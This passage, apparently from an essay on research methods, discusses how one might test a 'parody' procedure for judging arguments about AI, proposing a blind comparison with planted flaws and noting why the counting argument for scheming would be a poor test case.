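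None of these studies tests the whole procedure. The closest result concerns the judge. Cooper and colleagues report that a model can rate a new argument fairly accurately when given the scoring guide and a few rated arguments against the same position. But the model is also shown the position under attack, so it isn't blind in the way a parody check requires.

A proper test could take sound arguments about AI, plant a known flaw in half of them, and compare the parody procedure with a judge who reads only the arguments themselves. It would need to count the flaws each method missed and the sound arguments it rejected. The counting argument for scheming would make a poor test case, because the overfitting parody has been public since 2024 and a model might remember it.
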